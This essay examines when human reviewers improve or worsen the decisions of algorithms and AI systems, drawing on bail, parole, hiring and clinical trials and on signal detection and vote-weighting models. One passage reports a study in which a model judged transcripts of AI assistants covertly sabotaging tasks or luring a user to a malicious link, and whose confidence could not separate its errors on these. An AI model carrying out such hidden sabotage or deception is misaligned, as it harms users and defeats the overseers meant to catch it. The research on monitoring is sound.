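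Much of this information was in the report that every judge received, so the groups differed in how they used it. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict misconduct. Low-skill judges also became stricter after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges did not change their behaviour.

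When 28 of the judges answered a survey about setting bail, low-skill judges gave more weight to race, and high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. Experience, gender and political affiliation made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

Part of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. Among defendants with the same risk score, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to release a defendant under supervision and 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, and they required money bail less often. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, these judges' defendants would have behaved better even if the judges were no better than the algorithm at choosing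 whom to release.

### Parole officers who raise supervision

The same ambiguity is much greater in a study of parole in Georgia. An algorithm there gives people leaving prison a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialized for 9 and 10. Parole officers can override it with a stricter or milder level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, compared 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to one of the cut-offs. Parolees whose officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years, depending on which characteristics the researchers controlled for. Overrides towards milder supervision made no significant difference.

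The override changes the outcome that researchers use to judge it, so a fall in rearrests is not enough to show that officers corrected the algorithm. Closer supervision may prevent offences whoever receives it. If it lowers rearrests by 7 points for anyone near a cut-off, choosing people at random for stricter supervision would produce the same 7-point fall. To show that officers knew something the algorithm did not, researchers would need to show that the extra supervision did more good for the people officers chose than it would have done for others with the same score.

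The parolees whom officers chose may also have been less likely to face a new arrest in the first place. Assamidanov and Powell argue the opposite, because officers tended to choose people with violent records, whom they presumably thought risky. If so, the true effect of stricter supervision is even larger than their figures suggest. But these parolees were also older on average and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, which points towards fewer new arrests. Random assignment of officers to parolees does not settle the question, since the main analysis compares parolees who received an override with those who did not, and officers chose who received one. (Powell works for the state department that supervises the parolees.)

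The finding about milder overrides may be more useful to an agency with a limited budget. Officers save time if they can relax supervision for some parolees without increasing rearrests. The estimated changes in rearrests are close to zero, but not precise enough to rule out an increase of one or two points.

### Managers who hire against a test

Employers have a selection problem like the courts', because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job in which the median worker stayed only 99 days. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they wanted.

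The ratings helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Introducing the test increased the time new workers stayed by about a quarter.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions possible in their applicant pools. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for the ratings in each pool. The researchers also found no evidence that these workers got more done per hour, which might have made up for their shorter stays. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should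 have ended up with better workers.

The evidence is weaker than in the bail study. The firms' data record who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all declined offers would seem to have ignored the test. Because the study compares managers, it also does not show what share of exceptions were mistakes. A manager who makes many exceptions could be right about some of them and still hire worse workers on average.

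### Physicians who use a language model

In trials based on written cases, the researchers know the correct diagnosis, so they can score every answer, including one that a physician rejects. But many of these trials report only the average scores of physicians alone, physicians with AI, and the AI alone. If physicians with AI score lower than the AI alone, the averages don't show why. A physician may never have asked the AI about the case, may have read its correct answer but kept her own wrong one, or may have started from the AI's answer and deliberately changed it.

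If the physician never asked the AI for a suggestion, she did not override it. If she skimmed past the suggestion, or considered it and concluded that it was wrong, she made a harmful override, but the remedies differ. A physician who skims may only need a clearer display, while one who considers the suggestion and rejects it needs better grounds for judging it.

In an early trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model in addition to their usual resources. According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), access raised scores by only 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8), while the model alone scored 16 points higher than either group. One proposed explanation was that the physicians lacked practice writing prompts. If so, many may never have seen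 the answers that gave the model its high score, and the trial provides little evidence about overrides.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, made consulting the AI part of the task. They had 70 American physicians work through up to six cases with a version of GPT-4 they had customized for diagnosis. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which gave its own assessment and listed where its assessment and theirs agreed and disagreed. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

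Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone scored highest, at 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section, but its score comes from only 30 graded responses, five for each case. Neither AI-assisted group differed significantly from the AI alone, but that does not establish that they performed equally well.

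In the second-opinion group, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's assessment, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The consultation helped more often than it hurt, but Everett and colleagues did not report whether the AI was right in each case, so an unchanged score could mean that the physician agreed with the AI or rejected good advice.

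For a trial, Bentegeac and colleagues recruited 97 physicians, mostly in France and three quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose up to ten complex kidney cases each. About half worked without AI. The others gave an answer, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the physician's three listed diagnoses. Physicians without AI were correct 37.2% of the time, those with AI 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%.

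In 178 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Physicians corrected their answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93, even though they could have listed the right diagnosis alongside two of their own and been counted correct. They had all seen the suggestion, so the 93 errors cannot be explained by physicians not consulting the AI. Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake, but the counts do not show how often physicians considered the suggestion and rejected it, or how often they gave it little thought.

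Only one of 69 answers that started out right became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers in the AI group, and GPT-5 was wrong on only some of those cases, so the result is limited evidence of how well physicians resist bad advice. Trials in which researchers plant errors in the AI's answers test this more directly.

The gain from AI within that group is also hard to interpret, because its members were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestion, compared with 37.2% for physicians who had no AI. They were somewhat less experienced, and they may have made less effort on a first answer they knew they could revise. The comparison between the two groups is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the rise from 25.4% to 57.5%.

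The 2026 dermatology study recorded the same sequence of answers. The trials used different cases and scoring, so the scores below can be compared only within a row.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | What the counts reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, 2026 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 67 harmful and 31 corrective overrides |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 93 wrong answers kept after a right suggestion |
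| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% | No separate first answer from the physician |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% | Scores before and after, without the AI's answer in each case |

Radiologists may also give AI too little weight. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomized study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, but its help did not make the group more accurate on average. The research team concluded that the radiologists had given the AI's output less weight than it deserved.

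All these trials used selected material, and the AI's lead may be smaller in practice. Bentegeac and colleagues note that a written case, unlike a real patient's record, gathers the relevant facts around a single diagnosis. They also cite a review in which language models beat the human group in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as tasks became more realistic and clinicians more experienced. Where the AI is not more accurate than physicians, the fact that they scored below its test result is not a reason to deny them the final say.

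Evidence from routine care mostly concerns written guidelines, which physicians can also override. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But they also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Perhaps this is because they know more, so some departures may reflect real expertise.

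### Which party was better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, to compare experiments that used different measures.

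Across 370 such results, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues showed a similar pattern in medicine. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

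The average combines two opposite results. When the AI alone was better than people alone, adding people lowered performance (g = −0.54), as one would expect from the arithmetic of overrides. When people were better, adding the AI raised performance above theirs (g = 0.46).

The exact figures deserve some caution. Results varied enormously between experiments, and whether the AI was better at a task was not randomized, so the tasks where it was better may differ in other ways. In a small experiment, luck also helps determine whether the person or the AI scores higher, which makes the higher score a slightly unfair standard. The experiments also predate the models of 2026, and results from when people were ahead are a poor guide to tasks where AI has since overtaken them.

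Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

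The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so people's overrides had to meet the same break-even ratio of about 2.7. On the hotel reviews, the overrides fell short of that ratio and lowered the number of correct answers by four per 100. On the birds, they raised it by 17 per 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

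## Whether the reviewer can tell the system's errors from its correct answers

The people who classified birds in that experiment must have been able to tell many of the AI's errors from its right answers. It takes both the hit rate and the false alarm rate to show this, because a reviewer who overrides everything has a hit rate of 100% and one who never overrides has no false alarms. Signal detection theory, a model psychologists use for judgments about whether something is present or absent, uses both rates to measure separately how well a reviewer can distinguish wrong answers from right ones and how readily she overrides.

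### Sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose that every answer from the system arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong answers tend to arouse more of it, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version of the model, her suspicion follows a bell curve for right answers and a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, *k*, is the level of suspicion above which she overrides. With the right answers centred on 0,

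*f* = 1 − Φ(*k*)

*h* = 1 − Φ(*k* − d′)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If d′ is zero, the hit rate equals the false alarm rate wherever she puts the criterion. Otherwise, lowering the criterion raises both rates, and only a higher d′ lets her catch more errors without rejecting more right answers.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures the same ability and is easier to picture. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen right one. The AUC is 50% if d′ is 0, 76% if it is 1, 92% if it is 2 and 98% if it is 3.

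The best criterion depends on how often the system is wrong. A 90% accurate system gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so she should override only at levels of suspicion that are more than nine times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. In this model, that means

*k* = d′/2 + ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) / d′

A neutral criterion lies halfway between the two centres, at d′/2. A reviewer who uses it judges each answer only by whether it looks more like a typical error or a typical right answer, and ignores how rare errors are. The table shows the results of using each criterion with a system that answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy.

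| d′ | Hit rate, best criterion | False alarm rate, best criterion | Final accuracy, best criterion | Final accuracy, neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.35% | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 46% | 1.8% | 93.0% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 78% | 1.3% | 96.6% | 93.3% |

With a d′ of 1, the reviewer does best by overriding fewer than one answer in 100, which raises accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. With a neutral criterion, she would override 35 in 100 and lower accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though her ability to tell right from wrong answers is the same. She would need a d′ of about 2.6 to break even with a neutral criterion.

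A reviewer who sets her criterion for overriding too high loses at most the gain she could have made, because accuracy stays at 90% even if she never overrides. She can lose much more accuracy by setting it too low.

The 12 radiologists whose overrides on knee scans lowered accuracy by about three points caught two thirds of the system's errors but also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. These rates correspond to a d′, a measure of how well they could tell errors from correct answers, of about 1.3. If the signal detection model describes them well, the same radiologists using the best threshold for overriding would have caught only a third of the errors and rejected about 4% of the correct answers, which would have raised accuracy by about three points.

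The assumption that the two curves have the same width matters because a single d′ describes a reviewer badly when, as is sometimes the case, a few of the system's errors are glaring and many look just like right answers. If 3 of the system's 10 errors in 100 cases are glaring and no right answer looks like them, a reviewer who overrides only those three raises accuracy by three percentage points, even if she cannot tell the other seven from right answers.

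### The reviewer's own confidence

A reviewer often suspects that the system is wrong because its answer conflicts with her own view of the case. If she is sure that a scan shows no bleeding and the program reports bleeding, she concludes that the program is wrong. Her confidence can be a good sign of the system's errors, depending on how well the system does on the cases where she is confident.

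Suppose the system is 90% accurate overall, and the reviewer feels sure of her answer on a quarter of the cases, where she is right 98% of the time. If the system is also 90% accurate on those cases, she should override it there whenever they disagree. Out of 1,000 cases, this raises the number of correct answers in the 250 she feels sure about from 225 to 245, and total accuracy from 90% to 92%.

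But people tend to feel sure about easy cases, and those may be easy for the system too. If the system is 99.5% accurate on that quarter, it makes about one error in the 250 cases and she makes five. The same overrides now lower total accuracy from 90% to about 89.6%. Her confidence and accuracy would be the same as before, so she could not tell from her own record whether her overrides were lowering total accuracy.

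### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

The theorem by Peng and colleagues generalizes this example. Any fixed rule that uses only the parties' calibrated probabilities can do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule always follows the same party except when another party is certain.

We can see why by applying the rule of following whoever is more confident to these 82 head scans, which use the construction in the proof.

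| Scans | Truth | System's probability of bleeding | Reviewer's probability of bleeding | More confident party's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No bleeding | 20% | 90% | Bleeding (wrong) |
| 1 | Bleeding | 20% | 100% | Bleeding |
| 36 | Bleeding | 100% | 90% | Bleeding |
| 4 | No bleeding | 90% | 20% | Bleeding (wrong) |
| 1 | Bleeding | 100% | 20% | Bleeding |
| 36 | Bleeding | 90% | 100% | Bleeding |

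The system and the reviewer are both calibrated. The system gives a 20% probability of bleeding to five scans, one of which shows bleeding, and a 90% probability to 40 scans, 36 of which show bleeding. The same is true of the reviewer. Each alone is right on 77 of the 82 scans (94%), while the rule is right on only 74 (90%).

The rule fails because a 90% probability is an average over 40 scans, four of which are exceptions. Those four are exactly the scans to which the other party assigns 20%, so whenever one party assigns 90% and the other 20%, the one that assigns 90% is wrong.

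The proof does the same for any rule that doesn't always follow one party. For each party, there is some combination of probabilities at which the rule goes against that party. Peng and colleagues use this combination to build a small set of cases, like the first three rows of the table, in which it occurs only where the rule's answer is wrong. On this set, the rule is less accurate than the party it went against and no more accurate than any other. Combining the sets for all the parties makes the rule less accurate than every party.

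The exception for certainty suggests a limited role for a human reviewer, which Peng and colleagues describe as overriding only obvious mistakes while the system decides everything else. But people who say they are certain are sometimes wrong. If a reviewer is right on 99% of the cases she feels certain about, and the system is right on 99.5% of them, overriding the system when they disagree on those cases still lowers accuracy. An institution relying on this exception therefore has to check how often reviewers who felt certain were right when they disagreed with the system.

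The theorem does not rule out learning from records of past disagreements. A hospital that had kept the results of the 82 scans would notice that whenever one party said 20% and the other said 90%, the one who said 20% was right. If it added this to its rule, it would get all 82 scans right.

The theorem also depends on the scoring method. If the final output is a probability, scored by its squared distance from the truth, averaging the parties' probabilities always scores at least as well as the worse party. The proof also does not obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers, such as most diagnoses.

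### Confidence as a guide on 952 questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well confidence works on real questions, which a worst-case theorem cannot show. It used 1,886 items on factual knowledge, reasoning, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. About 420 people recruited online answered the items, with three to five people per item, and rated their confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and also rated its confidence. For each item, the researchers took the people's majority answer and the model's majority answer. They then set aside 300 items that were too easy for the model and used part of the rest to calibrate confidence and choose rules, which left 952 items for the test.

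The model was right on 68.9% of the items and the people on 49.9%. On 8.9% of the items, the people were right and the model was wrong, so always choosing whichever was right would have given about 78% accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried three rules with confidence thresholds, and the best scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model. That gain equals about 4 items, out of the roughly 85 on which people could have corrected the model.

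One rule gave an item to the raters when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and it scored 69.2%. Another rule also required the raters to be confident, and it scored 69.3%, so the raters' confidence added almost nothing.

The raters were lay people, and some were given graduate-level questions in chemistry and physics. Experts might be better at knowing when they are right. The study was also far too small to measure a gain of this size. The researchers estimated that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting one, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive. The result is compatible with no gain or a somewhat larger one, but it would be hard to reconcile with a rule that found most of the 85 items.

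The clearest result is that the model's confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on some tasks but not on others. On a sample of 191 items from eight of the sources, the confidence scores had an AUC of about 0.81, meaning that in about 81% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model was more confident in the right one. On 306 transcripts in which raters and the model judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring and calibrating the model's confidence on these transcripts, and all gave about the same result. In the hardest set, where an AI agent sometimes carried out hidden sabotage during an ordinary task, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high.

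Better calibration cannot fix this. The model was right on 76.8% of these transcripts, so if it had simply stated 77% confidence every time, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would have given no help at all in finding the errors. A reviewer who checks only the answers a model is unsure of would therefore have missed most of what she was there to catch. (Section 6 turns to settings where routing by the system's confidence did work.)

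### Physicians who accept planted errors

Researchers can test directly whether experts notice a system's errors by planting some. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Half of the physicians received the model's advice unchanged. The other half received advice in which the researchers had inserted errors on three of the six cases.

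Physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, three of which came with sound advice, so they understate how much accuracy fell when the advice was wrong. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians given altered advice were right only about 62% of the time on the other three. Some of those correct diagnoses may not have been overrides, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice made physicians less accurate than no advice would have.

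An earlier experiment with radiologists reported results separately for correct and incorrect suggestions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
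|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study is usually cited for the second column of figures, which shows that wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced readers more often than not. The first column shows that all three groups gave a wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms on which the suggestion was right, so the same people who accepted most of the errors also rejected many correct answers.

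Inexperienced readers overrode about 20% of the wrong suggestions and about 20% of the right ones, so their disagreement with a suggestion carried almost no information about whether it was wrong. Very experienced readers corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and overturned 17.7% of the right ones, a ratio of 2.6. On the last 40 mammograms, 70% of the suggestions were right, and at that accuracy overrides help only if the ratio is above 2.3. The very experienced readers' overrides would therefore have raised accuracy slightly, but would have lowered it if 75% of the suggestions had been right.

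### Lay judges who reject correct accusations

The lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues shows the opposite failure more plainly. Participants saw a fictitious model's verdict on statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, along with its degree of confidence. They then gave their own verdict on the same sliding scale, from surely a lie to surely true. The more accurate model's verdicts separated lies from truths with an AUC of 0.90, while the verdicts of participants who had seen them had an AUC of 0.76.

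Participants departed from the model's verdict most when it classified a statement as a lie, and the more confident that verdict was, the further they moved towards believing the speaker. When the model classified a statement as true, the size of the departures did not grow with its confidence. The scale could explain part of the growth for lie verdicts, since a verdict at the very end leaves room to move in only one direction, but that would apply equally to confident verdicts of truth. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse someone based on a machine's verdict. Participants who thought they were better than the model at spotting lies also departed further from its verdicts.

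The model's stated confidence could not help participants spot its errors in this experiment, because the researchers had assigned it at random. The accurate model was right about nine times in ten whatever its stated confidence, so participants had no good reason to reject its confident accusations in particular. Untrained people judge lies at chance level, which corresponds to a d′ near zero. A reviewer with a d′ near zero cannot improve a system that is right more than half the time, whatever her criterion. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same outcome, in which a model was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule it.

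### Why a remedy for one failure can worsen the other

A hospital will tell its physicians to be more sceptical if it worries that they accept the system's errors, or to trust the system more if it worries that they reject its correct answers. Either message mainly changes how readily physicians accept the system's answers (their criterion), rather than how well they can tell which answers are wrong.

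A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who uses the best criterion for a 90% accurate system catches 46% of its errors and raises accuracy to 93%. If warnings persuade her to catch 80% of the errors, her false alarm rate rises from 1.8% to 12%, and accuracy falls to 87%, below the system's own 90%. A training course that tested her only on planted errors would show a large improvement. If the hospital instead reassures her until she catches only 20% of the errors, accuracy falls from 93% to just under 92%.

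Trials with planted errors can make scepticism look better than it is. In the Pakistani trial, half of the cases in the altered group came with wrong advice. On yes-or-no questions, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion is 69% accurate after overrides, however accurate the system is. Her overrides therefore raise accuracy by 19 points if half of the system's answers are wrong, but lower it by 21 points if a tenth are wrong.

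Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a coloured traffic light and the average of three other language models' accuracy ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

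A benchmark score is the same for every case, so it can only change how much the physicians trust the advice in general. A traffic light that turns red more often for wrong advice than for correct advice gives them new information about each case, which raises d′. It could let them catch more errors while also rejecting less correct advice. The trial tested both cues together and reported one overall score, so it doesn't show which cue helped, or whether physicians with the cues rejected more correct advice. Because the advice contained errors in half of the cases, catching more of them could have raised the score even if the physicians also rejected more correct advice.

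Xu and colleagues found the trade-off when they tested ways of helping people and separately recorded results for items the model got right and items it got wrong. They used 122 test items on which GPT-5-mini was unsure of itself, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. For others, the model split the problem into smaller questions, which the participants worked on before the model put together a final answer.

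| Help given | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The suggestions helped participants when the model was right, but the small gain when it was wrong could be due to chance. Participants adopted 77% of suggestions when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they could only weakly tell the difference. Splitting the problem into smaller questions kept participants from relying on the model's answers, but it also lost the benefit of the right answers and produced no clear gain where the model was wrong. Splitting failed completely on the transcripts of deceptive assistants. In one gardening conversation, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model split the problem into ten questions about weeds, ground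 cover and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

A traffic light based on other models may also work less well outside a trial. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, researchers wrote the errors into the advice, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. When ChatGPT produces an error itself, other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and show a green light. If the light's mistakes are independent of the physician's, the two together distinguish errors better than either does alone. With a 90% accurate system, a light with a d′ of 2 would add 3.0 points by itself. A physician with a d′ of 1 could add only a tenth of a point on her own, but combining her judgment with the light in the best way would bring the total gain to 3.9 points.

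## Whether the reviewer and the system make different errors

A reviewer and the system she reviews catch more errors together than either does alone only if they miss different errors.

### How error correlation limits the gain

Error correlation measures how far the reviewer and the system tend to be wrong on the same cases. To calculate it, mark each case 1 if the reviewer would get it wrong and 0 if she would get it right, do the same for the system, and take the ordinary correlation between the two lists. The result, written φ, is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they coincide more often than that. It is a rescaled version of C, the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected under independence:

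φ = C / √( *a*(1 − *a*) · *r*(1 − *r*) )

For a 90% accurate system and an 80% accurate reviewer, the square root is 0.12. Since Ω = *r*(1 − *a*) − C, the share of cases on which only the reviewer is right is

Ω = 0.08 − 0.12φ

and someone who always picked the right party in a disagreement would reach an accuracy of 0.98 − 0.12φ.

| Error correlation | Cases in 100 on which both are wrong | Ω | Accuracy of a perfect chooser | Disagreements in which the system is right |
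|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 (lowest possible) | 0 | 10.0 | 100% | 67% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 98% | 69% |
| 0.20 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 95.6% | 74% |
| 0.41 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 93.1% | 81% |
| 0.67 (highest possible) | 10.0 | 0 | 90% | 100% |

The reviewer makes twice as many errors as the system, so at most half of her errors can coincide with the system's, and the correlation cannot reach 1. A correlation of 0.41 is therefore worse than it may seem. If the errors were independent, someone who always chose correctly between the two could gain eight points, but this correlation removes about five of them.

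A higher correlation also makes a disagreement more likely to be the reviewer's mistake (last column). Even if she and the system were never wrong together, the system would be right in two thirds of their disagreements. The fact that they make different errors therefore doesn't by itself justify her overriding a more accurate system every time they disagree.

### How much an independent opinion should count

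Suppose the program reports bleeding on a head scan and the radiologist reports none. Assume that bleeding and no bleeding were equally likely beforehand, that each party is as accurate on scans with bleeding as on scans without it, and that their errors are independent. If there is bleeding, the chance of this pair of answers is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. If there is none, it is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The odds are therefore 18 to 8 that the program is right, a probability of about 69%.

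These odds are the program's own odds of being right, 9 to 1, divided by the radiologist's, 4 to 1. Each further independent opinion multiplies the odds if it supports the program and divides them if it does not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each party in effect casts a vote with the weight

*w* = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

where *p* is that party's accuracy, and the side with the larger total is more likely to be right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state as a theorem that no rule for combining the votes is more accurate under these assumptions. For a proof they refer to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, who studied groups such as the heads of a firm's departments, who share a goal but differ in ability. If one answer is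 more common than the other, its own log-odds count as an extra vote for it, and everyone's weights stay the same.

A party that is 90% accurate has a weight of 2.20, and one that is 80% accurate has a weight of 1.39. The system therefore outvotes a single reviewer every time, even if their errors are independent. Two reviewers who both disagree with the system have a combined weight of 2.77, which is enough to outvote it.

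If the two reviewers' errors are also independent of each other, both reviewers are right on 64% of the system's errors and both are wrong on 4% of its right answers. In 100 cases, overriding the system whenever both disagree with it corrects 6.4 errors and introduces 3.6. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8%, the same as a majority vote among the three.

With a 95% accurate system, the same majority vote lowers accuracy. The system's weight is 2.94, more than the reviewers' combined 2.77. Their joint overrides correct 3.2 errors in 100 cases and introduce 3.8, so accuracy falls to 94.4%. Adding a third reviewer and overriding the system only when all three disagree with it would raise accuracy to 96.8%.

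Two equally accurate, independent reviewers should outvote the system only if it is less accurate than the figure in the second column.

| Accuracy of each reviewer | Highest system accuracy at which two dissenting reviewers should prevail |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

Weak reviewers can still be useful when the more accurate members of a group disagree with each other. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two members of a group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. If the best two decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't, accuracy is 92.7%. A hospital whose program and senior radiologist were equally accurate could use junior staff to settle disagreements between them.

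In another example, the members' accuracies are 55%, 60% and 70%, and the group is most accurate when the 70% member decides alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule. Feld and Grofman note that a group's practical question is often whether adding certain people would make its decisions more or less accurate. These examples show that the effect of adding someone depends on who is already in the group, even though each person's weight does not.

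### When the reviewers share each other's errors

The second reviewer helps much less if she tends to make the same errors as the first. Suppose that each reviewer is 80% accurate, and that their errors are correlated with each other but independent of the system's. If the system is 90% accurate, a majority vote of the three has an accuracy of 92.8% minus 12.8 percentage points times the correlation between the reviewers' errors. The vote is less accurate than the system alone once that correlation exceeds 0.22, and at 0.4 it is right only 87.7% of the time.

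Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose errors are correlated, finding the best rule within each group, and then giving each group a single vote weighted by its accuracy. If two reviewers both report no bleeding and their errors are independent, they are 16 times as likely to be right as wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they are only 6.8 times as likely to be right, which is too little to outweigh the system's odds of 9 to 1.

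Adding more people does not solve the problem. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for the number of independent experts to which a panel of *J* experts is equivalent when they make numerical estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another:

*n* = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between experts' errors is 0.4, two experts are worth 1.4 independent ones and ten are worth 2.2. A panel of any size is worth at most 2.5.

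When errors are dependent in some ways, even unanimous agreement can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Shapley and Grofman imagine three advisers, one of whom is always wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are usually right and err independently. If all three agree on a yes-or-no question, they must all be wrong, so the best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority and reject a unanimous verdict. Real experts are unlikely to behave like this, but the example shows that the weights derived above can mislead if errors are not independent.

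### A second person who breaks ties

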